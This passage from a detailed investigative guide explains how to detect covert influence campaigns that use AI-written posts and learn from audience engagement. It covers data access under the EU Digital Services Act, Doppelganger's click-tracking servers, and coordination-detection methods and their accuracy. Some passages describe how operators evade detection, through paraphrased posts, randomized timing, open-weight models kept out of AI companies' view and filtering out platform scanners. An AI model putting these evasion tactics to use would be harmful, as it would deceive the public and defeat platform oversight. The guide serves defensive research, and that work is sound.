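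All the tests start from a full list of the campaign's posts and when each one went out. If an account edited a post, the investigator also needs every version and the time of each edit. Otherwise, replies to the old wording will look like replies to the new wording.

The list has to include deleted posts. Suppose the operator of the invented campaign against the congestion charge splits the posts evenly among the four arguments in each of the first two weeks, and each argument's reply rate stays the same. In the second week, the operator also deletes every post that drew no outside reply. A researcher who collects the posts from both weeks afterwards will find that posts about danger rose from 25% of the total to 40%, while posts about the city's character fell from 25% to 13%. That shift looks like the result of a bandit algorithm, even though the accounts wrote the same mix in both weeks.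 Moderators can cause the opposite error. If they remove the posts that upset people most, they may erase the posts the operator was shifting toward, and a campaign that was learning will seem not to have changed.

The investigator also needs to know how many people saw each post. Suppose posts about danger draw 1,000 replies from 200,000 views, and posts about fairness draw 500 replies from 50,000 views. The fairness posts have the higher reply rate, 1% against 0.5%, so an operator who can see the views may sensibly shift toward them. An investigator who has only the replies would see the campaign moving toward the argument that drew fewer of them, and might wrongly conclude that it was ignoring its audience.

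Records of responses also need to show when each response arrived. The total under a post today includes replies that arrived after the operator's decision and can't have influenced it. To test whether a change the operator made on Monday was a response to the replies, the investigator needs the counts as they stood that morning, so somebody must have recorded them repeatedly during the campaign.

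Finally, the investigator needs evidence that links the accounts to one another, such as shared devices or web domains. If the list of accounts leaves out half the campaign, or includes real residents who happen to oppose the charge, every later measurement will describe the wrong group.

### What each of four observers can see

The platform has the most complete records, covering logins, devices, views and often posts that users have since deleted. It can also log when someone checks an account's statistics, because opening the statistics page or using a program to request reply counts sends a request to the platform's servers. A platform might discover that someone checked the figures for 40 supposedly unrelated accounts every Monday at nine, an hour before the accounts' messages changed.

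This telemetry remains useful when the writing is convincing. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) found generative AI in every covert network it described, yet Meta had identified those networks through their behavior, technical traces and connections. But a platform's records cover only its own service, and they don't show what an operator did with the figures after reading them. An operator can also read public counts without logging in.

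Outside researchers can see public posts, the counts displayed beside them, and advertisement archives. They can compare several platforms and publish the results, but they cannot see login or device records.

An AI company sees the prompts its customers write, the files they upload and any fine-tuning they run on its servers. If an operator uploads a spreadsheet of reply counts and asks for more posts like the ten most successful, one conversation contains the audience data, the decision to imitate the successful posts and the new posts. No other observer is likely to have such direct evidence that the messages depend on audience responses.

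However, Anthropic says its "visibility into these operations ends once it's live", and it then relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies. In the Bangladeshi case, it found matching videos on several channels but couldn't identify all the channels that had published the operation's output. The operator had also rotated through 29 Claude accounts, which the company had to connect before it could see even the production side in full.

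The people a campaign targets hold records of its private conversations. When the Iranian opposition group's agent impersonated an activist, the activist's contacts had the agent's messages on their phones. On services with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp, the platform can't read the messages, so a recipient may be the only person outside the operation who can supply them. But each recipient usually has just one conversation. To find out whether the agent's approach changed over time, an investigator would need conversations from many people who talked to it on different dates, and most of them wouldn't know they had anything to report.

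No single observer sees the whole cycle. In the invented campaign, an AI company could see Monday's request for more posts about danger and the platform could see the residents' replies, but neither could see both. If the operator tallied those replies on a private computer, none of the four would see that step.

### What open-weight models hide

When an operator runs an open-weight model on machines they control, the prompts, engagement data and records of training runs stay with the operator, and the model's developer doesn't see them. The developer may know that someone downloaded the model, but many people download the same files, often from another company's site. A firm that rents computers to the operator may have payment records and processor usage logs, but these wouldn't normally show what the model was learning to write. Confirming that such an operator has fine-tuned a model will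 usually take a seized server, a leak or a cooperative insider.

Some operators will still leave a partial record because they use several models. The Malaysian platform's developers used Claude to build dashboards, and an operator could do the same while writing the propaganda with a private model. In that case the AI company might see a request for software that collects reply counts every hour and saves them as training examples. That would be a strong lead, though it wouldn't prove that the operator trained a model.

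### The traces left by measuring an audience

Operators commonly measure clicks with tracking links. A tracking link takes the reader to a server that the operator controls, which records the click and forwards the reader to the article. If the operator gives every variant its own link, the server's log shows which variant drew the most clicks. An investigator without access to the server may still notice many links with different codes that pass through it and end at the same page.

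The Russian campaign known as Doppelganger, which spreads imitations of real news sites, used Keitaro, a commercial product that advertising agencies normally use to measure their campaigns. Bavaria's domestic intelligence service (BayLfV) examined two of the campaign's servers, one for links on X and one for Facebook, and published the results in *Interne Details zu russischer Desinformationskampagne „Doppelgänger“*. Between May 2023 and July 2024, the operators created 7,983 entries in the software, each for a piece of content they were distributing. The surviving logs contain 828,842 clicks over 250 days, or about 3,300 a day.

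For each click, the software stored the time, the visitor's location and operating system, and whether the visitor seemed to be a person or a bot. The operators tested most links before release, so the first click often came from one of the Russian internet addresses that they also used to manage the server, which can help tie a link to its operator. The operators also filtered visitors by location, language and browser, partly to keep out the platforms' scanners. An investigator who opens such a link from the wrong country may therefore never reach the page that the intended readers see.

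BayLfV found that the operators watched the click figures continually and says they collected the data to steer their content. Statistics exports ran around the clock, apparently automatically, while people created new entries by hand, mostly during office hours. This is much better evidence of measurement than the Malaysian dashboards, because the clicks came largely from outside the operation. But the agency doesn't identify any message that the operators changed because of the clicks. It says they chose topics from the day's news, so the content would have changed even if nobody had looked at the statistics.

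The click logs also begin only on November 1, 2023, because Keitaro automatically deletes old data. BayLfV believes that the months before October 2023 were a test phase, after which the operators adopted a stricter system for naming entries and produced far more of them. By the time the agency obtained the servers, Keitaro had already deleted the clicks that might have shown whether the operators based those changes on results.

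Finding Keitaro on a server is weak evidence by itself. Confiant's *Tracking Software Weaponized by Criminals* notes that both ordinary marketers and criminals use it, and that a customer can install it on most hosting services within minutes. A contractor may hold the records rather than the organization directing the campaign. DomainTools, a security firm, believes a company called Structura ran Doppelganger's redirects and tracking for the wider operation.

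Tracking links are also easy to abandon. Meta reports that Doppelganger's main advertisements on its platforms now carry no links, although some offshoot campaigns still use redirects. An operator who gives up links loses the click data but can still count likes, replies and shares.

Collecting those counts leaves a different trace, because software has to request them repeatedly to keep a dashboard current, often at fixed intervals. The platform can look for one customer or internet address that keeps checking the same group of accounts. Many legitimate companies do this for their clients, so the pattern is suspicious mainly when whoever runs the accounts pretends they are unconnected.

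Operators can also measure opinion more directly. According to an FBI affidavit quoted by emptywheel (2024), the Social Design Agency, a Russian company behind Doppelganger, tracked social media accounts to judge the campaign's effect on public opinion. Its lists covered about 2,800 people, including supporters and critics of Russia. More recently, Meta removed a Russian network that promoted favorable articles about the Kremlin envoy Kirill Dmitriev to Americans while surveying Americans on whether they liked him. A survey could give an operator a better reward signal than clicks, but this network often asked leading questions and published results as propaganda, so measuring opinion may not have been the surveys' main purpose.

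### What outside researchers can get in December 2026

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from the largest platforms and search engines. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers apply directly to the company for public data and to a national regulator for data the public can't see. The regulator can award them "vetted" status and request the data on their behalf.

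#### Requests for non-public data

The second route could supply the most useful records, such as past view counts and links between accounts. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They must also show that their work concerns systemic risks in the EU and that they need the data they request. A university team studying election interference could qualify under these rules, but an AI company's own investigators could not.

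This route is still new. The delegated act setting out the procedure took effect on October 29, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). As of June, the Irish regulator, which handles requests to the many platforms based in Ireland, had not yet issued its first formal demand for data, according to the law firm Matheson. A platform can appeal against such a demand, so an investigator shouldn't count on this route during a short election campaign.

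Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that researchers may not know enough about a platform's records to say exactly what they need, and that the rules leave open which categories of data platforms must provide. A narrow request is most likely to succeed. For the invented campaign, it might list the 200 accounts and ask for each post's hourly views and replies over ten weeks, and the times of edits, deletions and visits to the statistics pages.

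Investigators may eventually be able to use the same route to request data from an AI company. Axel Bruns, a media researcher, noted in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that the EU has newly designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the law. Requests for users' prompts would raise serious privacy objections, so investigators would have a better chance of obtaining aggregated figures.

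#### Public data from Meta and TikTok

Researchers can already apply for access to public posts through the Meta Content Library and TikTok's Research API, an interface that lets software request data. To find out how much these tools leave out, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, used controlled accounts to record more than 4,000 posts as Instagram and TikTok recommended them during two election periods. When they searched for the same posts through the tools, they could retrieve about 50% of the Instagram posts and 75% of the TikTok posts.

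The main cause at Instagram was a rule that gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the minimum to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. In Bekavac and Mayer's sample, the current rule would exclude only 2.5% of posts. The rule could exclude a far larger share of a covert campaign's posts, because new fake accounts often have few followers. Those accounts can still reach people by replying to popular posts.

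The platforms' official research tools are also slow to show new posts. New TikTok videos can take up to 48 hours to appear in the research tool, and posts from new accounts on Meta's platforms can take up to four days. Interest in Doppelganger's articles faded within 24 hours, even when they had drawn many clicks. A researcher who waits for the official tools can therefore miss most of the audience's response, and will never see a post deleted before the tool records it.

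Bekavac and Mayer also checked how quickly posts disappeared from TikTok. By March 4, 2025, a week after they stopped collecting posts, 23% of all the posts were gone. Only 54% of political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Some of the missing posts had more than a million views.

Researchers can't always keep their own copies either. Meta sends them lists of posts they must delete, and TikTok requires them to refresh their data at least every 30 days and remove anything no longer available. A study of drift can lose its early evidence halfway through. Recording posts live, as Bekavac and Mayer's accounts did, avoids much of this loss but can conflict with the platforms' terms, so an investigator should get legal advice before starting.

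Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) describes an archive, inside the Content Library, of formerly public posts from covert networks that the company has removed. Qualified researchers can use the archive to study how known campaigns changed over time, but not to find campaigns that Meta has missed.

#### X's data and its price

X offers free access only for research covered by the Digital Services Act and charges everyone else, according to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026). It has changed its prices and limits several times since it ended general free access in 2023, so an investigator should get a current quote before designing a study. Bluesky, a smaller rival, has an open interface.

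The number of requests needed depends heavily on how often investigators record responses. The invented campaign publishes 4,200 posts a week. Checking each post hourly for a day, then daily for six more days, takes 30 readings per post, or 126,000 for each week's posts. Even if one request returned 100 posts, that would be 1,260 requests. Bekavac and Mayer found that official research tools can limit users to about 1,000 requests a week. An investigator with a tight limit would learn more by following a random sample of posts closely than by collecting one final count for every post.

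Access to X's data may improve soon. The European Commission fined the company €120 million for breaking transparency rules, including those on researchers' access. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to make advertising more transparent and open more public data to researchers, and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to TeleSíntese's *X, de Elon Musk, se curva à Lei de Serviços Digitais europeia* (2026). The deadline is about mid-January 2027. X is challenging the fine with the US government's support, Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reported.

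#### Archives of political advertisements

Advertisements used to give researchers in Europe some of their best public evidence, because Meta's public ad library shows the different texts an advertiser ran, with ranges for spending and views. But Meta stopped accepting ads about politics, elections and social issues in the EU on October 6, 2025, and Google has also withdrawn from political advertising there. Researchers can still study older campaigns because Meta keeps these ads in the library for seven years.

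A covert operator can continue by buying ads that don't look political. One network that Meta removed in 2026 ran patriotic ads without overt political content to attract an audience in France and several African countries, then showed political posts to its followers. It spent about $21,400 on ads. An investigator who searches only the political archive would miss a campaign like this. EU law also requires the largest platforms to keep a public record of all ads, but only for a year after each ad last ran, so researchers should save suspicious ones promptly.

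### How companies share what they find

Each company sees only part of a campaign, so companies exchange indicators, which are details such as web domains, internet addresses and account names that help others recognize the same operation. Meta publishes some of its indicators on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, and exchanges others privately with selected companies under legal agreements. Anthropic shares its indicators with industry partners. Anthropic's investigation in Kenya began with a tip from OpenAI about an operator who had returned to OpenAI's service, and its case in the Central African Republic began with a tip from outside investigators.

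Indicators are most useful for finding accounts. In the French advertising agency's case, Anthropic published a technical identifier that linked about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one operator. A platform could search for accounts that posted links to those sites.

To investigate whether a persuader is learning from its audience, companies would also have to share a timeline. An AI company could tell a platform when an operator uploaded engagement figures and when the instructions changed, without handing over the full conversations. The platform could then check which messages were doing best at the time and whether the next posts became more like them. Even this limited exchange would need a legal basis, since the records might include information about innocent users.

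The table assumes the AI company hosts the model. If the operator uses an open-weight model for everything, the AI company can't run any of these tests.

| Test | Platform | Outside researcher | AI company | People targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the accounts belong together? | Yes, on its own service | Partly, from public behavior and shared links | Partly, if one customer writes for them all | Rarely, but they can report suspicious contacts |
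| Is the campaign testing messages? | Yes, with data on who saw each variant | Partly, from public posts and ads | Can see plans and drafts, but not whether the test ran | Only if many people compare messages |
| Has the content drifted? | Yes, if it keeps deleted and edited posts | Yes, if collection began early enough | In drafts, but not in published posts | Only within the conversations they have kept |
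| Do later messages depend on responses? | Partly, and it can run experiments on the feedback that accounts receive | Weakly, from repeated counts and later posts | Yes, if the operator uploads results and asks for changes | Not from a single conversation |

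## Finding the accounts that belong to one operation

Investigators have to group the accounts before they test for learning, because an operation can learn without any single account showing it. Suppose the operator of the invented campaign against the congestion charge assigns each of the four arguments to 50 of the 200 accounts, and no account ever switches. After a week of counting replies, the operator doubles the posting rate of the 50 accounts that warn about dangerous side streets, from three posts a day to six, and silences the 50 that defend the city's character. The shift in argument appears only in the totals, where posts about danger rise from 25% to 50%.

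Even if the accounts do switch arguments, one account posts too little to show it. If the operator raises the share of posts about danger from 25% to 40%, an account that posts 21 times a week goes from about five such posts to about eight, and chance often produces a difference that large. Across all 200 accounts, the same shift raises the count from 1,050 to 1,680, which chance can't explain.

### From shared behavior to clusters

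The standard method looks for accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes it generally enough to cover many earlier versions. The investigator first guesses what accounts under common control would do alike. For example, an operator promoting a website would have many accounts link to it. The investigator then collects a matching trace, which is any recorded behavior that accounts can have in common, such as links, reposts, posting times or wording.

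*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes the reasoning behind a common approach to finding coordinated accounts: many people may share the same link, but they are unlikely to do so repeatedly and within a short time of each other unless they coordinate.

Rare links are better evidence than popular ones, so the next step is to weight them more heavily. The usual weight is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which comes from text search:

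weight of a link for an account = times the account shared it × log(N / n)

N is the number of accounts in the data, and n is the number that shared the link. If every account shared the link, N / n is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the link gets no weight.

Each account now has a list of weights, one per link. Cosine similarity compares two such lists:

similarity of A and B = sum of (A's weight × B's weight) / (√(sum of A's squared weights) × √(sum of B's squared weights))

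The result is 0 if the accounts have no links in common and 1 if they share the same links in the same proportions.

In this invented example, 1,000 accounts discuss the congestion charge. A local newspaper article appears in the posts of 100 accounts, an obscure blog post about a crash in those of 10, and a cycling club's page in those of another 10. With base-10 logarithms, one share of the article has a weight of 1, and one share of either of the other pages has a weight of 2. (Any other base would give the same similarities.)

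| Account | Shares of the article | Shares of the blog post | Shares of the club's page | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1, 4, 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2, 0, 2 |

For A and B, the similarity is (2×1 + 2×4 + 0×0) / (√8 × √17), or 0.86. For A and C it is 0.50, and for B and C it is 0.17. If the investigator had used the raw counts, A would have looked equally similar to B and C, at 0.80 each. With the weights, A is more similar to B than to C because A and C share only the popular article, while A and B also share the obscure blog post.

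Cosine similarity ignores how much an account posts. Two accounts that have each shared only one link get the maximum score of 1 if it is the same link. Investigators therefore first drop accounts with too little activity. In one study, Pacheco and colleagues dropped every account with fewer than ten reposts.

The last step is to keep only the strongest connections, such as the top 0.5%, and treat each set of accounts that remains connected as a cluster. With a cutoff of 0.8, A and B would form a cluster and C would drop out. If B also resembles D, then D joins the cluster even if it has nothing in common with A.

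An operation that tests messages can easily show up as several clusters of accounts. For example, accounts that complain about cost may link to articles about prices, while accounts that warn about danger link to crash reports. An investigator who treats these clusters as separate campaigns won't compare the message variants, and so will miss the test. When Pacheco and colleagues combined reposts with shared links in one study, they found separate clusters, which they took to suggest independent campaigns. They may be right, but one operation that divides the work among its accounts could produce the same clusters. It is worth checking whether clusters share servers, devices or account creation dates before treating them as separate campaigns.

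### What the method has found

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method in five cases on Twitter (now X), using a different trace in each. One trace was the handle, the name beginning with @ that one account can give up and another can then take. Few honest users share handles, so the team treated every shared handle as suspicious and found 7,879 accounts that had shared one. One group of six accounts rotated among seven handles, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and posed as fundraisers for both sides.

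One research team looked for accounts that had posted the same or nearly the same images in posts about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. It found 315 such accounts in three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. In posts about the Syrian civil war, accounts that reposted the same messages formed two groups, one praising the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organization, and the other attacking them.

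The fifth case was a search for people who talk up a cryptocurrency to sell it at a higher price. The team connected accounts that repeatedly posted within the same half-hour periods. Some of the resulting clusters promoted coins, but many consisted of coordinated accounts posting spam or advertising about other things.

European broadcasters recently found a similar mixture under their own news posts. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports on at least 17.5 million comments left on nine news outlets' Instagram and Facebook accounts between April 2025 and March 2026. The manipulation included political campaigns, commercial spam and hate speech from bots, and Iran attracted more coordinated inauthentic activity than any other topic. After finding a cluster, somebody therefore still has to read the posts to work out what the accounts are for.

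### How accurate the method is

Pacheco and colleagues checked some of their clusters by hand. Such checks can show how many of the accounts in a cluster are really coordinated, but not how many coordinated accounts the method missed. Measuring that requires a list of accounts from known campaigns.

Twitter published lists of accounts that it had removed and linked to state-backed campaigns. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) used these lists to test the method on 9,663 campaign accounts from China, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, and Egypt and the UAE (counted together). It compared them with 158,822 accounts that had used the same hashtags in the same periods.

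The team's main score was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a method ranks a random campaign account above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. They scored each trace first with the cutoffs that earlier studies had used, then with the cutoffs that worked best on this data. The last column shows how many of a campaign's accounts had any connection through that trace, as a range from the lowest country to the highest.

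| Trace | AUC with earlier cutoffs | AUC with the best cutoffs | Campaign accounts with a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same links | 0.61 | 0.72 | 44–94% |
| Same reposts | 0.55 | 0.69 | 58–94% |
| Same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 | 17–82% |
| Rapid reposts of the same users | 0.53 | 0.62 | 11–71% |
| Similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 | 32–90% |

The earlier cutoffs did little better than guessing. The best cutoffs did only moderately well, and the team could find them only because it already knew which accounts belonged to campaigns. No single trace worked for every campaign. Shared links connected 94% of the Russian accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones, while shared reposts connected 94% of the Cuban accounts.

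Luceri and colleagues got better results by scoring each account on how many others it resembled, instead of how closely it resembled any one of them. Their measure, eigenvector centrality, gives a high score to an account connected to many accounts that are themselves well connected. This raised precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign, by 0.42 on average. Recall, the share of campaign accounts the method finds, stayed about the same. When the team also combined all five traces, connecting two accounts if any trace connected them, the average AUC reached 0.83.

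Eigenvector centrality can miss a small campaign because it favors the largest dense group in the data. A big fan club, for example, could outscore an operation with 200 accounts. Investigators should calculate it separately within each cluster or topic.

The highest scores came from a classifier trained on accounts already known to belong to campaigns, which reached an AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 0.96. It did less well on harder tests. When campaigns from every country were mixed together, precision was 0.95 but recall was 0.70, so the classifier missed three campaign accounts in ten. The team also trained it on earlier years and tested whether it could identify accounts that would join campaigns later. Precision was nearly perfect, but the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, only passed 0.70 once the data reached 2017. A classifier like this is most useful to an investigator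 who has already found part of a network and wants to find the rest.

Even these results may be too favorable. The campaign accounts had about 5,100 tweets each on average, because Twitter had released their full histories, while the ordinary accounts had about 81. This gave the campaign accounts far more chances to match another account's posts. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that differences in activity could affect their results, and that nobody outside Twitter knows exactly how the company identified the campaigns. Accounts from any campaign Twitter missed could be among the "ordinary" ones. Covert accounts also make up a much smaller share of a real platform than the 6% in this data, so false alarms are a bigger problem there.

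#### No agreed answer key

These difficulties are common across the field. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) reviews 125 papers and finds no shared definition of coordination and too few datasets in which the coordinated accounts are known. Many researchers just inspect their clusters and judge whether they look plausible. Others use Twitter's lists or build simulations, like the one in which Orlando and colleagues had AI agents promote a candidate. Most studies examine Twitter and one type of behavior at a time, though recent ones have added traces such as reused audio tracks on TikTok.

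Researchers also disagree about how close in time two actions must be to count as coordinated, with the reviewed studies using windows from one second to more than a week. Mannocci and colleagues say researchers usually choose similarity cutoffs arbitrarily, and that a cutoff suited to one dataset can't simply be reused on another. An AUC from one paper is therefore a poor guide to how the same method will perform on a new case.

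Pacheco and colleagues suggest a more principled way to choose a cutoff. The investigator randomly reshuffles which accounts shared which links, thousands of times, and calculates the similarities after each shuffle to see how often a score as high as 0.86 would arise by chance. The cutoff has to be high because there are so many pairs to compare. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so a similarity with a one-in-10,000 chance of arising at random would turn up about 50 times. Exceeding the cutoff is evidence only that a pair's behavior isn't random, and two cyclists who read the same local blog would exceed it too.

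### What AI writing changes

The accounts in Luceri and colleagues' data were active between 2010 and 2020, when the easiest way to post a lot was to copy and paste. A language model can word every post differently with almost no extra effort, so exact copies are no longer a reliable way to link accounts.

Comparing the meaning of posts instead of their wording doesn't solve the problem, because people who agree about a congestion charge write posts with similar meanings even if they have never heard of each other. Luceri and colleagues compared meanings using a model that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This method is the "similar text" row in the table, and it was the weakest of the five.

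Accounts in one operation still share whatever the operator needs all of them to do. In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues predicted that operators would use language models to paraphrase posts, but that the paraphrases would still contain the hashtags needed to reach the intended audience. They searched posts from around the 2018 American midterm elections for accounts that used the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day, and found 1,809. The same reasoning applies to anything else the prompt requires, such as a link, a slogan or the name of a particular school.

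Operators also find it hard to avoid shared targets. An operator who wants to influence a local vote has to reach local voters, so the accounts will tend to reply to the same people and in the same discussions. An investigator can apply the method above to the posts that accounts reply to instead of to links. Repeated replies to the same few undecided residents then count for much more than a reply to a famous politician.

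Timing is easier to disguise. A scheduler can add random delays, and Luceri and colleagues left synchronized posting times out of their method because those times did little to identify campaign accounts. The delay before a reply may be more useful, though a careful operator could vary that too. The Zurich experiment's comments usually appeared about fifteen minutes after the original post, and a group of accounts that all keep to a similar delay would stand out from people who reply whenever they are online.

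The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* summarizes a 2023 study by Yang and Menczer of fox8, a network of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts. The accounts used ChatGPT to write posts, added stolen pictures, promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news sites, and replied to and reposted one another. Yang and Menczer found that coordination patterns could expose the accounts, but the best available detectors of AI text couldn't tell them from human ones. Fox8 was rather careless by today's standards, and a network whose accounts never interact with each other would be harder to find.

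#### Personas that are too consistent

*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* studied campaigns that used fake accounts to imitate popular movements and found very similar patterns in all of them. Its explanation is that the staff hired to run the accounts don't care about the cause as members of a real movement do, so many put little effort into distinct personalities or varied behavior. AI weakens this clue because a model doesn't need motivation to write as 200 different residents.

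Olejnik (2025) suggests in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* that an account whose character stays unusually stable across very different conversations may be automated. In the study, four small models that can run on ordinary computers played eight political personas, each defined by an ideology, style, tone and stance. They replied to 180 discussions from r/changemyview, the forum used in the Zurich experiment. A version of one of the four models scored how well all 11,520 replies, including its own, fitted their personas. The choice of persona affected behavior more than the choice of model did. When the models had to answer a counterargument, they expressed their assigned ideology more strongly and produced more extreme content.

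To use consistency as a test, an investigator would need to know how consistent real people are, but Olejnik's research questions are about how models and personas compare with each other, not with human accounts. Many people are predictable online, especially about politics. Consistency also describes one account at a time, so it alone can't show that two accounts belong together. It could still help investigators follow an operation over time. If the persona matters more than the model, an account should stay recognizable after the operator replaces the model behind it.

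### Detecting machine-written text

AI-text detectors look for statistical patterns, such as a preference for predictable words. A thirty-word post contains few of these patterns, and an operator can change them by editing the prompt or fine-tuning the model. The detectors failed on fox8, which shows that good results on prepared examples may not carry over to real accounts. Yang and Menczer reported this failure in 2023, and both models and detectors have changed since, but an investigator still shouldn't use a detector's result on a single post as evidence against anyone.

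Many weak verdicts together can be more informative than one alone. *Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) found that classifiers with limited reliability could still reveal campaigns, as long as a large amount of artificial content appeared at the same time.

A burst of AI posts is easier to detect than the same number spread over time. Suppose a detector flags 40% of AI posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. In an hour with 1,000 human posts, it flags about 50, give or take 7. If a campaign adds 100 AI posts in that hour, the number of flags rises to about 90. The jump is easy to see even though most of the flagged posts are still human. If the campaign spreads the same 100 posts over a week, its 40 extra flags are hard to notice among some 8,400 false ones.

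Counting flags per account can find slower campaigns. An account that posts 21 times a week should get about one flag if a person writes it and about eight if a model does. If the detector's mistakes are independent, picking out every account with at least five flags catches about 96% of the AI accounts and only 0.3% of the human ones.

But the detector's mistakes probably aren't independent. If it wrongly flags one post by someone who writes formally or in a second language, it will probably flag many of their other posts too, and adding up the flags makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Adding up flags by topic or by hour can mislead in the same way. When a news event leads thousands of people to quote an official statement, the number of flags may jump without any campaign.

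#### The 2024 election study

Grimme, a member of the team behind the 2023 study, extends this approach in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (*PLOS ONE*, November 2026) by combining the detector's results across users, periods and topics. In a controlled test, Grimme used a GPT model to write artificial messages and placed them in streams of real posts. The best detector was based on RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, and its combined results revealed clear patterns from the planted campaigns. Grimme then applied the approach to posts about the 2024 American presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity.

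The result from the controlled test is more trustworthy than the one from the election. Grimme knew which messages in the test were artificial because he had planted them, but nobody has a list of the artificial posts from the election. A rise in flagged posts could come from covert campaigns, from ordinary people using ChatGPT to tidy up their writing, or from a change in what people wrote about as the vote approached. Real operators may also have used models and prompts unlike those that produced the planted messages.

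Researchers could check this by running the same detector on posts from the 2020 election, before ChatGPT existed. If the share of flagged posts also rose as that election approached, the 2024 rise would be weak evidence of AI use. They could also check whether the accounts in the flagged groups share obscure links, servers or creation dates, which the detector doesn't use. X could run the best check, which is whether the accounts had common logins or devices.

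Outsiders may struggle to repeat the analysis on the same posts. Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues blame platforms' strict data-sharing rules for a shortage of test sets, and propose building artificial campaigns instead (*Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*). These let researchers compare detectors fairly, but they can't confirm what happened in a real election. For now, the election finding is best treated as a reason to investigate particular groups of accounts, not as a measure of how much covert AI campaigning took place.

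### Real movements also coordinate

Suppose a residents' association emails its 300 members a suggested post against the congestion charge, and most of them publish it that evening. A search for similar text would connect those accounts immediately, but it could easily miss the operator's 200 accounts because a model words each post differently. An investigator who relied on that search alone would accuse the residents.

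Investigators can't tell from matching posts whether the people behind them are honest. The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found in one day of hashtag sequences consisted of 404 accounts that had used an app called Backfire Trump to call for stricter gun laws. Another group consisted of two accounts that had promoted an animal welfare group's list of endorsed candidates.

Coordination is inauthentic when the accounts mislead people about who is behind them. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organized to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally they didn't plan to attend. Mannocci and colleagues report that Facebook's head of security said the company wouldn't have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behavior, because it didn't use fake accounts or try to mislead Facebook's users. Whether coordination is deceptive is also a separate question from whether it is harmful. Some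 participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities to avoid government reprisals, while some hate groups operate under their own names.

Evidence of deception therefore has to be about who is behind the accounts. If 40 supposed neighbors log in from the same device, or one account claims to be a nurse in March and a bus driver in April, somebody is probably making up the people. Members of the residents' association would have separate devices and histories, and the association could confirm that it sent the email. A burst of new accounts is weaker evidence, since a real controversy also brings new people to a platform.

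Software that estimates whether an account is a bot can't settle the question either. In two of the three cases where Pacheco and colleagues checked, most of the coordinated accounts had bot scores typical of humans. People can run fake accounts by hand, and some honest accounts are openly automated.

Many real clusters will contain both kinds of account. Residents may repost the operator's messages because they agree with them, and the operator's accounts may join the association's campaign. It helps to sort the accounts into those with direct evidence of common control, those with only similar behavior, and those that look like genuine supporters. The investigator can then run later tests on the first group alone and again with the second group added. If an apparent sign of learning shows up only when the second group is added, it may come from ordinary people reacting to the news.

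### Choosing the accounts before testing for learning

The evidence used to group the accounts shouldn't also be used as evidence that they learned. Suppose an investigator searches thousands of accounts for those that switched to the danger argument in the second week, and calls them a network. The network will show a sharp shift toward that argument in the second week because the investigator selected for it. Even a random crowd of honest residents would contain enough such accounts to produce the pattern.

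Grouping accounts by shared links, devices or reply targets is safer than grouping them by the arguments they make, which should be left for the later tests. If the grouping has to use content, the investigator can use the first few weeks to choose the accounts and test for learning only in the weeks that follow. Either way, the investigator should finalize and date the list before anyone compares the accounts' messages with the replies they drew. Accounts found later can go into a second analysis alongside the first.

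## Recognizing message testing

An investigator who has settled on a list of accounts can look for tests in those accounts' posts. So far, the variants in the invented campaign against the congestion charge have been its four arguments. An operator can also test smaller differences, such as two endings for the same warning about dangerous side streets. The posts aren't labeled, so the investigator has to work out the versions from the text.

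### Sorting posts into variants

The investigator first groups posts that make the same point. Software that compares the meaning of posts was poor at identifying campaign accounts, but it is better suited to this task. The investigator already has evidence that the accounts belong together and only needs to sort their posts.

The software may still separate a furious post from a calm one that makes the same point, or join two posts just because both mention schools. To reduce these errors, a language model can restate each post's main claim in a plain sentence, such as "the charge will push traffic past schools", and the software can group the restatements. Investigators should read a sample from each group and finalize the groups before looking at the replies. Otherwise, they may be tempted to keep redrawing a group until one version seems to win.

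Within each group, the investigator then records how the posts differ. These three invented posts all warn about traffic near schools:

| Post | Tone | Length | Claimed identity | Evidence | Closing request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worried | 40 words | Parent | None | Asks what readers think |
| 2 | Worried | 42 words | Parent | None | Asks readers to vote no |
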